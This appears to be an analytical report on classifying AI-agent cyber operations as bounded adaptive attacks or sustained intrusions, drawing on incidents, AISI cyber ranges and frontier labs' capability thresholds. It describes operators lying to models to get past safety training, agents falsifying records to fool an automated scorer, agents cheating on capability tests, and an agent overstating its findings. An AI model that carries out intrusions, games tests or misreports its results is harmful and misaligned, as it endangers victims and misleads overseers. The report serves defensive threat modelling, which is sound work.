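Skill at deception does not imply skill at stealth. The Mythos 5 agent kept up several false identities at once, but AISI's security team discovered the operation because the agent's use of Tor set off an alarm. Its fluent lies are not evidence that it could hide in a network for a year.

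The two can even conflict, because a false message has to reach somebody, and that person may check it, as the GitHub user did with the agent's code. A thief who needs only one afternoon can accept this risk, but an intruder who hopes to stay for years has good reason to say nothing until technicians start asking questions, when it may still have to lie.

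## Telling an adaptive attack from a sustained intrusion

An analyst can classify an operation by answering four questions in this order:

1. Does the objective need access after the first success?
2. Did the attacker establish lasting access, or try to?
3. Did the method change in response to feedback?
4. Did the attacker deceive anyone, and if so, whom?

The objective comes first because it separates bounded operations from sustained ones. Every attacker needs access until the job is done, so the analyst should ask what the attacker would lose if completely locked out the day after finishing. Help Net Security reports that in the six-hour credential campaign Mandiant investigated, the attacker worked from inside the first victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses. Losing that account halfway through would probably have stopped the campaign, but the operation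 was bounded because losing it a day after the campaign ended would not have undone the theft of thousands of credentials.

Analysts can check that answer by looking for lasting access. A backdoor suggests that the attacker meant to come back, but some attackers plant one out of habit. Sysdig found that the agent in the JADEPUFFER extortion had established persistence, but the operation was still bounded, because an extortionist can collect a ransom without further access. The thief who read a councillor's email for fourteen months planted nothing and still ran a sustained intrusion. When the presence or absence of a foothold conflicts with the apparent objective, the analyst should classify the operation by its objective but record the conflict, in case the first reading of the objective was wrong.

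A change of method means grade 4 or higher on the adaptivity scale. A bounded operation is an adaptive attack if it reaches this grade; otherwise it is neither that nor a sustained intrusion. Deception never changes the category, but the analyst should record whom it was aimed at.

Each answer also needs a confidence level. High confidence means logs, instructions or another direct record support the answer and no other reading fits well. Moderate confidence means the answer has direct evidence, but a second reading is plausible or the evidence comes from a single source that nobody has checked. Low confidence means the analyst is inferring the answer from how such attackers usually behave. "Unknown" is also an acceptable answer.

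An analyst can't be more certain of the category than of the judgements it depends on. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that an objective was bounded and 70 percent sure that the method changed. If those judgements are independent, there is a 56 percent chance that both are right and the operation was an adaptive attack.

### The four combinations

| | Bounded: the result survives a lockout | Sustained: the value depends on keeping access |
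|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: the method changes | Adaptive attack. Case: the Hugging Face incident | Sustained intrusion. Case: Operation Snowball (provisional) |
| Fixed: the method stays the same | Neither category. Case: the six-hour credential campaign | Sustained intrusion. Case: a mining script for camera servers |

"Fixed" includes attackers that repair a failed step without changing their method, which is why the six-hour campaign belongs there.

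The mining script reached Symantec's honeypot a day after the "Skynet" agent's instructions did. According to Help Net Security, it was written to look for folders used by a video-streaming program for cameras and hide cryptocurrency-mining software in the first one it found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) adds that the script was meant to erase logs. Its author had written all these steps in advance. Mining software earns money only while it runs, so the objective is clearly sustained. However, the honeypot never ran the script, so nobody can tell from this case how long the software would have lasted.

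Operation Snowball is a less certain case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes research by Malbear Labs, which found the attacker's working directory unprotected on the internet. The directory held more than 70 transcripts of an agent attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted. The operator named a range of targets, put three machines off limits, and otherwise mostly sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked one of its exploits, the agent changed its approach without being told to, and when the software blocked a tool for carrying traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement. Both changes were responses to a countermeasure, although an automatic one.

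The agent gained a second foothold, collected dozens of sets of credentials, and reported finding backups of the system that monitors the provider's customers. An intruder who planned to stay would want all of these, which makes them better evidence of a sustained intrusion than the operation's length. It lasted more than two weeks, but duration alone doesn't make an operation a sustained intrusion. A thief who wanted the millions of patient records that the agent also claimed to have reached might collect the credentials too, so confidence in the objective is low. Malbear's account also doesn't establish that any victim confirmed the agent's claims. Volt Typhoon could be classified as a sustained intrusion with much more confidence, but its operators were human.

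A single objective is either bounded or sustained, but a campaign can include both kinds. Each time Volt Typhoon returned to copy a password database, its aim was bounded, because the group could use the copy even if the victim locked it out the next day. But the campaign as a whole depended on keeping access. Analysts should therefore state whether they are classifying a single break-in, an agent's task or a whole campaign.

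Deception can occur in any of the four combinations, including when a fixed program sends the same fake invoice to ten thousand people. An intruder may also adapt for years without deceiving anyone.

In AI operations, attackers often also lie to the model that does the work. The attackers in the Taiwan operation told their models that they were doing authorised security testing, according to CyberScoop. The operators of the "Skynet" agent told the model that reading files full of passwords was ordinary development work. These lies are meant to get past a model's safety training, so an attacker whose model never refuses doesn't need them. If an analyst records only "deception: yes", defenders may look for impostors among their suppliers when the attacker lied only to the model.

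### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is harder to classify, because the AI's part and the whole campaign fall into different categories under the rule.

According to Anthropic, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next.

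Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and later decided whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network, and which data to take and keep. These decisions took little time. In Anthropic's illustration of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its illustration of a database theft, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

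Those few minutes are the most useful for classifying the campaign, because a person who decides what to keep is acting on the operation's purpose. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures labour and would be the same whether the group wanted one document or years of access.

Claude also made mistakes. It claimed credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that checking these claims slowed the campaign down. Investigators have to check such claims too. If an agent recorded in its notes that it had established persistent access, they need to confirm that the access existed before using the notes as evidence.

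| Question | Claude's part | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Need for access after the first success | No, the task ended with a sorted collection of data (moderate confidence) | Yes, for at least some victims (low confidence) |
| Lasting access | Yes, Claude created a backdoor account (moderate) | Yes (moderate) |
| Change of method | Yes, later steps depended on what earlier ones found (moderate) | Yes (moderate) |
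| Deception | The operators deceived Claude (high) | The same (high) |

In Anthropic's illustration of the database theft, Claude creates the backdoor account before it downloads the results, sorts them by intelligence value and writes a summary. The theft didn't require the account, but somebody could use it to get back in.

Anthropic writes that evidence "suggests" the attackers handed persistent access to additional teams for sustained operations after the first campaigns had collected the intended intelligence. It doesn't describe this evidence, name the teams or say what they did, so confidence in the sustained objective is low. Confidence in the change of method is only moderate because Anthropic describes a framework that adjusted its requests to what it discovered, but gives no example of Claude replacing a failed method.

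The deception is better documented. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and persuaded Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone lying to the victims' staff.

On this evidence, Claude's part was an adaptive attack, but the campaign was a sustained intrusion for any victim whose access the attackers handed to other people. Claude kept detailed notes on the services it had found, the credentials it had stolen and how far each attack had got, and Anthropic says these notes made it easy for one operator to take over from another. An agent that can't hold a network for a year can still contribute to an intrusion that lasts a year, if people take over afterwards. Threat modelers who dismiss sustained intrusions because current agents are bad at long operations will miss this kind of handover. Anthropic's ban on the attackers'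 accounts may not have ended such an intrusion.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. The campaign's category stays the same even if people did more of the work than Anthropic thinks. Doubts about its success matter more to the classification, because attackers who failed to get lasting access would have had none to hand over.

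### Hugging Face, Taiwan and Symantec's agent

The Hugging Face incident was an adaptive attack. Most of the agents wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, and they would have kept what they learned after a lockout. Confidence is high that the agents changed their method, but moderate that this was their objective, because the counts of motives rely on other agents' reading of the transcripts. The deception that investigators found consisted of falsified records meant to deceive the scorer, not Hugging Face.

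The Taiwan operation is provisionally classified as an adaptive attack, with low confidence in the objective. The agents copied more than 2,500 personnel records, which no lockout could undo. But they also set up persistent access on one application, and HotNews.ro's *Agenți AI au atacat agenția de siguranță nucleară a Taiwanului* reports that 84 of the 85 accounts they broke into also gave access to a department's internal information system, including pages for managing equipment. Those accounts would be valuable to an intruder who meant to stay. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream has linked the operation to a Chinese-language operator but not to a state or a known group, so an analyst can't infer the objective from a sponsor's known habits. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports the digital ministry's statement that the affected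 bodies successfully "handled" the incident, which could mean anything from changing some passwords to a complete clean-up.

The agent Symantec described was designed for sustained intrusions. Confidence in this objective is high because its instructions told it to mine cryptocurrency and reinfect the machines it lost. They also told it to steal databases, which is a second, bounded objective. Nobody has observed the agent at work, so it is unknown whether it would change its method.

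### When the category changes

A classification describes an operation up to a particular date, since operators can change their purpose after breaking in.

JADEPUFFER may be an example of an adaptive attack that became a sustained intrusion. Callahan (2026), in *The Ransomware That Runs Itself*, reports that the same actor later used new ransomware, ENCFORGE, against the same environment. The return is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how the operation should be classified. If the actor came back through persistence left over from the first attack, the foothold had become valuable in itself and the analyst should reclassify the operation as a sustained intrusion. If the actor broke in again through a flaw that nobody had repaired, these were two bounded attacks on the same victim.

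Any of these events should make an analyst reopen a "bounded" classification:

- The intruder comes back after obtaining the apparent result, or checks that its way in still works.
- The intruder restores its access after defenders have removed it.
- A different set of tools or working habits appears behind the same stolen account, which suggests that somebody else has taken over.
- Investigators find a foothold that the completed task doesn't explain.
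- Someone offers access to the victim's network for sale.

Restored access is the strongest of these signs, because the intruder worked to regain access after getting the result. An unexplained foothold is weaker evidence, for the reasons given above, and the passage of time alone is not a reason to reclassify. A change in working habits used to be good evidence of a handover between groups, but it is becoming less reliable because an operator who connects a different model to the same backdoor may leave traces that look like a new group's.

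The opposite change also happens. If the operator of the agent in the power company cuts the electricity, the operation has served its purpose, and losing access no longer matters much to the operator. The analyst should then add a disruptive attack to the record and leave the earlier months classified as a sustained intrusion.

For the same reason, analysts should keep each old classification with its date and the evidence for changing it. If they overwrite the old ones, every theft that became a foothold will look as though somebody had planned long-term access from the start.

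### Would a score work better?

A two-by-two table is crude, whereas a score can rank hundreds of attackers, place similar cases close together and change gradually as evidence arrives. Guru and colleagues built such a score for the 832 accounts in Anthropic's sample, and their method is a good argument for scoring.

Traditional risk equations multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any one of them is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues instead sum three components: the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. If an inexperienced user accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself, multiplying would give a score of zero because the user had no harmful intent, but summing still brings the case to somebody's attention. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the sum doesn't predict whether an attack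 will succeed.

Adding the components together also hides where the points came from. Suppose a score out of 100 is the sum of three components. A theft with components of 30, 20 and 10 scores 60, and so does a long espionage operation with 10, 20 and 30. Yet only the espionage victim's defenders still have to worry about an intruder who needs to get back in.

Reporting the components separately would help, but none of Guru and colleagues' three components measures whether the attacker needs continued access. A fourth component could measure this, but it would make the same distinction as the category. A security team with hundreds of cases and few staff should use a score to decide which cases to open first and the category to decide what to look for in each.

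### Thin evidence in the first days

The questions are easiest to answer after an investigation is over, but defenders have to act at the start. In many cases there is little to classify at any stage. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an operator who used an AI agent, along with some manual work, to attack more than 460 targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could confirm three successful exploits, which gave the attacker only some basic data. An analyst can record that the agent looked up other vulnerabilities when its first attempts failed, but can't tell what the operator would have done with lasting access.

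Evidence can also be hard to process quickly. Werner writes that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with AI tools, safety filters in several leading models blocked the requests.

Both problems are real, and they are the reason for the confidence levels. Some questions can also be answered sooner than others. A victim may find a new administrator account or a corrected command in the logs within hours, long before anyone understands the objective. Irregular argues that in GTG-1002 each request looked like ordinary security work, and that only the sequence of actions over time revealed an intrusion. On the first day, an analyst can usefully record "objective unknown, lasting access attempted."

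Sophos' classification by degree of AI autonomy may be easier to apply at this stage. Sophos recommends it as a quick label when an incident comes in, before analysts turn to more detailed frameworks. Analysts can use this label alongside a provisional category because the two describe different things.

Early evidence occasionally includes an explanation of what the attacker is trying to do, which human attackers rarely leave. Slashdot's *AI Agent Executes 'First' End-To-End Ransomware Attack* notes that the code the JADEPUFFER agent sent to its victims contained the agent's reasoning in plain language.

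A more lasting weakness is that much of the public evidence comes from careless operators. Malbear found an open directory, Dream found an online archive, Google found an exposed server, and Unit 42 could read its attacker's files because the agent had accidentally started a file server in its own home directory. Operators who intend to stay in a network for years have more reason to be careful, so published AI cases probably include too few sustained intrusions.

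### Attackers who share the same tools

If many attackers use the same few models and free frameworks, their operations may look alike. The Taiwan attackers used two open-source frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. Unit 42's operator used Hermes with the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the agent in Operation Snowball also ran on a DeepSeek model. All three operators apparently worked in Chinese. Their use of the same free software gives an analyst little reason to treat them as one group, since anyone can use it.

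In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested how far this resemblance goes. They gave an attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 the ATT&CK profile of one of five state-linked groups: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and the Lazarus Group from North Korea. Each version attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on two organisations in a military exercise. An AI defender, running on either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, had 30 minutes to prepare. Testing every combination of group, network and defender took 20 runs of about six hours each.

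The researchers report that every run began with the same three techniques: scanning for targets, looking for network services and guessing passwords. Their eight-technique list for one run omits scanning, so this claim is slightly too strong, but the early stages were certainly very similar. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agent also took over the defenders' tool for managing computers and used it to send commands. None of the five profiles included this behaviour.

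Differences between the groups appeared later, and only when the agent got far enough. On the company network, it compromised between 2 and 12 machines in every run, and between 55 percent (Lazarus) and 80 percent (APT29) of the observed techniques also appear in the imitated group's official profile. On the military network, the agent mostly got stuck at the edge and showed almost no behavior specific to any group.

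Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone could now pass for a state-backed group, and that attribution based on techniques is collapsing. The runs' similar beginnings are good evidence for a weaker claim, that early techniques reveal little about who is behind an AI agent. The 55 to 80 percent figures are less convincing evidence that the impersonation succeeded. Well-known groups share many techniques, so the figure for APT29 would mean more alongside a figure for how well the same runs matched the other four groups. No run first got in through deceptive emails, although one on the military network sent some without success. The researchers also found no custom malware, encrypted command channels or attempts to hinder forensic investigation. Several of these groups are known for such methods, and an experienced analyst might notice their absence.

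The researchers list other limits. They used one attacking model and one framework, which could have produced much of the similarity. A preliminary test with a different framework reproduced the distinctive features of two groups. The study covered only five of more than 140 documented groups. A language model wrote the first analysis of each run's logs, and a person then checked that analysis. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the study's main framework.

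An operation can still be classified without attribution, because none of the four questions is about the attacker's identity. But analysts do lose a common shortcut. When they believe they have found APT44, which is known for destructive attacks, they may assume that the objective is disruption. Similar techniques are not enough to support that assumption if an agent can copy part of the group's profile from a public web page.

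The study also leaves open whether agents would converge in how they behave over months. ATT&CK describes APT29 as a group that stays hidden in networks for a long time, and no agent can demonstrate that in six hours. Operations that look identical in the first hour may still be distinguishable by whether the intruder returns after getting what it came for and what it does when a password stops working.

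## What capability tests and company thresholds measure

Before an AI company releases a model, it has to judge what an attacker could do with it. The company tests the model and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will require further assessment or safeguards. Most of these tests and thresholds concern bounded attacks, so a high score is strong evidence that a model can break into a system but only weak evidence that it could maintain access afterward.

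In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden data as proof. In an exploit-development test, it receives a program with a flaw and must write a working exploit. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, which testers can run with or without defenders.

| Test | Objective | Adaptivity | Duration | Persistence | Strategic deception |
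|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Bounded | Repairs and changes of route | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Exploit development | Bounded | Mostly repairs | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Range without defenders | Bounded | Changes of route across many machines | Hours or a few days | The agent may set up lasting access, but nobody tries to remove it | Not measured |
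| Range with defenders | Bounded | Responses to countermeasures | Hours | Measured only if defenders remove access the agent already has | Rarely measured, because the range usually contains no people |

The tester sets the objective in all four, so none of them measures what an agent would pursue on its own. Simulations designed to detect unrequested attacks, such as the one AISI ran on software supply chains, measure that better.

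### Capture-the-flag tasks and exploit development

Models have improved so much at capture-the-flag tasks that many of the tests are now too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

An agent working on such a task gets error messages and can try something else, so the test measures some adaptivity. But the target never reacts to being attacked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, points out two other weaknesses in its February 2026 report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. The tester tells the model exactly what to look for, which a real attacker often has to work out, and the model may have seen published solutions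 during training.

Agents also look up solutions during tests. In one experiment on a commercial training network, a team of agents appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the agents had found solutions online. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An attacker could also search online, but wouldn't find a published solution for a real company's network.

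Exploit-development tests, such as the ExploitGym test that led to the Hugging Face incident, measure one skill in more depth. The agent quickly learns whether its exploit works and can correct it, so the test mainly measures how well the agent repairs failed steps. This skill matters for both categories because a thief and a long-term intruder both need a way in. However, the test ends once the exploit works, before the hard part of a sustained intrusion.

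### AISI's ranges without defenders

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to find out whether models can combine these skills. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, and the steps form nine milestones, so testers can see how far a failed attempt got.

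Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

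Nobody was defending either range, and the agent started with access to the network. AISI didn't penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. The Frontier Model Forum lists staying hidden among the abilities that a range can test, but an agent in The Last Ones had no reason to hide. Some steps involve establishing access, so an agent can get credit for creating a foothold, but nobody then restarts the machine or changes the passwords to see whether the foothold survives.

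On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

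AISI spent five months building the range, where the agents had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password from the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run.

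Zero Energy is the best test evidence so far that an agent can change its route. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An agent following a list of known attacks would have had little chance of succeeding, because AISI had not included a known route.

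The test was easier than AISI intended, though. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, but they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections. The simulated machines ran automatic security software, but there was no security team or AI to respond to the attack.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing power or human guidance could improve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says more cautiously that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both can be right, because the models may well be better at breaking in than the test could measure, but the test provides almost no evidence about how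 long they could stay in once defenders were looking for them.

### When an AI agent defends the network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the defender ran on either the same model or a much smaller one. The defender also had administrator rights and knowledge of the network that the attacker lacked.

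The researchers' main claim is that defenders reduced attackers' success *to* between 0 and 55 percent. Balassone and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, later said the defenders reduced it *by* 0 to 55 percent, which would mean that they never stopped much more than half of the attack. The results fit the original wording better, but only for the more effective defences.

| Network | Defence | Attacker's result |
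|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, 60 minutes | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags |
| | Every machine defended | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines, 60 minutes | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| | Every machine defended | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours |
| | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
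| | Smaller model | 11 of 13 machines in under 5 hours |
| Military network | None | Full control after about 48 hours over five sessions |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 machines in about 7 hours |
| | Smaller model | 0 of 15 machines in under 5 hours |

The 55 percent figure apparently comes from the company network, where the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11. Defending only one machine helped much less because the attacker usually got in through another.

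Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test counted only flags. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set every server's firewall to reject connections, which at a real company would also shut out customers and staff.

The military network comparison also favours the defenders. The undefended attacker took about 48 hours in total to gain full control, while the researchers stopped the defended runs after seven hours or less. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker controlled only 3 machines. The Opus 4.6 defender held the attacker to zero, which is still better, but describing the change as "from full control to zero" exaggerates the defender's effect. Each defended result on the two larger ranges comes from a single run.

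Defended ranges are still the best of the four tests for measuring adaptivity, because the attacker faces an active defender. On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every user's password but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and read a new administrator password from the defender's commands in its logs. The attacker responded to a countermeasure, which is grade 5 on the adaptivity scale. This episode is weaker evidence of persistence, because the defender had a 30-minute head start and the attacker may never have held the old passwords.

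On the military network, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker within 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker adapted repeatedly over about six more hours to get around the block but did not regain access.

These ranges can also measure how quickly a defender notices an attack, but early detection doesn't guarantee protection. On the company network, the smaller model detected the attacker about ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but then locked itself out of its own machine and failed to save anything.

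Balassone and colleagues argue that running their later six-hour tests for longer would not have changed the outcomes, because the company network always fell or reached a stalemate within two or three hours, and attackers on the military network ended up repeating the same scans. This is a fair argument about whether the attacker gets in, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would still have access a week later, after a clean-up.

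### What a time horizon measures

AISI also summarises progress as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself could take more or less time.

A time horizon has no fixed relation to how long an intrusion lasts. Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years but did very little in them between password thefts, so one of those intrusions might need only a few weeks of human work. Reverse-engineering a difficult program could take as much human work, yet an agent might do it in an afternoon without having to avoid detection.

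AISI calculates cyber horizons from self-contained tasks, not from its ranges. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. To compare models over time, it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million in The Last Ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar rate, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

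The newest models' time horizons are hard to measure because the test tasks are too short. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It might also complete tasks of 20 or 100 hours, but this set has none long enough to test that.

### The 2028–2030 forecast

The researchers who coined the term HACCA, for an agent that could run whole cyber campaigns unaided, extrapolated from these trends, using doubling times of seven months for software tasks and eight for cyber tasks. They gave 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs become feasible. They called the extrapolation naive and said it depends on continued progress and on the test tasks being a good stand-in for real operations.

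The calculation needs a starting horizon H₀, a target horizon H₁ and a doubling time d. The time until the target is

T = d × log₂(H₁ / H₀).

Suppose an agent in January 2026 can reliably complete tasks that take a person four hours. One person working full time does about 128 hours of work in three weeks, or 512 in three months. Ten people do 5,120 hours in three months.

| Target | Date if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Date if it doubles every 4.7 months |
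|---|---|---|
| One person, three weeks | Mid-2029 | Late 2027 |
| One person, three months | Late 2030 | Late 2028 |
| Ten people, three months | Late 2032 | Early 2030 |

At the slower rate, the dates for reaching the one-person targets fall in or near the forecast's range. AISI's faster rate makes those dates roughly one and a half to two years earlier. The choice of target affects the date just as much. A HACCA has to match ten experienced hackers working for several months, but it might do this with many copies that each need a shorter horizon. This also assumes that copies can divide up a campaign as well as a human team does.

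The dates also depend on the assumption that success on longer tasks of the same kind would make an agent a HACCA. AISI's tasks have no defenders, and the agent doesn't have to find computing power, hide its servers or survive a shutdown. An agent could reach a 512-hour horizon on these tasks and still lose access the first time a victim changed passwords. The forecast is therefore more useful as a warning about offensive skill than as an estimate of when agents will carry out sustained intrusions autonomously.

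### The wording of company thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Companies revise these documents, so a threat model that cites a threshold should give the version and date. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold had not changed by August 2026, when the company restated it in full. The table paraphrases four companies' thresholds and marks what the wording of each covers.

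| Company | Threshold | Adaptation | Duration | Persistence | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Probably needed, not stated | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attack strategies from a general goal | Implied by "novel strategies" | No | No | No |
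| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks, including extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Not stated | No | No, but it covers stealth | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Not stated | No | No | No |
| Meta | Compromises a well-protected corporate environment from start to finish, finds and exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or causes widespread economic damage through long-form fraud and scams | Probably needed, not stated | No | No | Yes, in the fraud threshold |

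Anthropic's wording comes closest to describing a sustained intrusion, because an intruder who means to stay for a year usually has to be hard to detect. However, it also covers a thief who is hard to detect for one afternoon. Google DeepMind's wording is broad enough to include a sustained intrusion but gives evaluators little idea of what to test. Of the four companies, only Meta makes deception part of a threshold, but that threshold concerns fraud against people and businesses, which need not involve entering a network.

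OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers some of the missing properties in its "research categories", areas that OpenAI studies but has not given thresholds. "Long-range Autonomy" is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without a person directing it, including deceiving people when necessary. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" covers surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. "Undermining Safeguards" includes a model deceiving its own overseers.

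These categories are close to duration, persistence and strategic deception, but they mainly concern the agent itself. An agent that survives a shutdown may still have lost access to every network it broke into.

The reasons for this separation are partly practical. To set a threshold for a capability, OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for harm, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Access prepared for later use fits both requirements badly, because nobody has a good test for it and a hidden foothold in a power company does no damage until someone uses it. But the blackout it makes possible would be immediate, so a strict reading of the second requirement could miss preparation for the kind of harm OpenAI wants to prevent.

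### Two routes to Critical, and the decision on Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level by meeting either of two conditions. One is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model could meet this condition without being able to run a campaign, since somebody else could use the exploits.

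The other route requires the model to devise a novel strategy against a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. This demands much more adaptivity, but a one-night theft could satisfy it. Neither route requires the model to keep its access afterwards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It based this on expert assessments and internal test results from the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI did not specify by which of the two routes Astra might have reached Critical.

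Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It also restricted the model's network and tool access, and had monitors check Astra's reasoning for risky behaviour in all agentic uses, including training. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September, two days before it began releasing the model.

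The Zero Energy results, published three months later, support the designation on the operations route. Both Astra models worked out their own attack on a hardened network, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. The test matches that route imperfectly because the network was simulated and the goal, one specific password record, was much narrower than a "high level desired goal". The test also did not measure whether Astra could find zero-days in many real critical systems.

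OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had reached the Critical threshold, which makes sense because waiting would have meant developing it under safeguards meant for a weaker model. But defenders can't tell from "Critical" or "cannot rule out Critical" whether to expect faster break-ins or intruders who are harder to remove, so a threat model should include the evidence behind the label.

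### Novices, experts and automation

The Frontier Model Forum finds that cyber thresholds have converged on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out attacks from start to finish on their own. It adds that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI.

The companies' wording supports the part about automation. OpenAI and Meta refer to attacks carried out from start to finish, and Anthropic refers to automating sophisticated attacks.

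The part about non-experts is harder to find in the thresholds' wording. Of the six companies in the Forum's table, only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the user is. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled" person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work. The other four describe what the model can do or what harm could follow, so their thresholds would apply to an intelligence service as much as to a novice. The Forum's report draws on discussions among its members, so it may be a better description of how the companies interpret their thresholds than of what they wrote.

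Microsoft is also an exception to the finding about skilled groups. Its Critical level includes a model that enables "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. None of the other five companies mentions such an actor.

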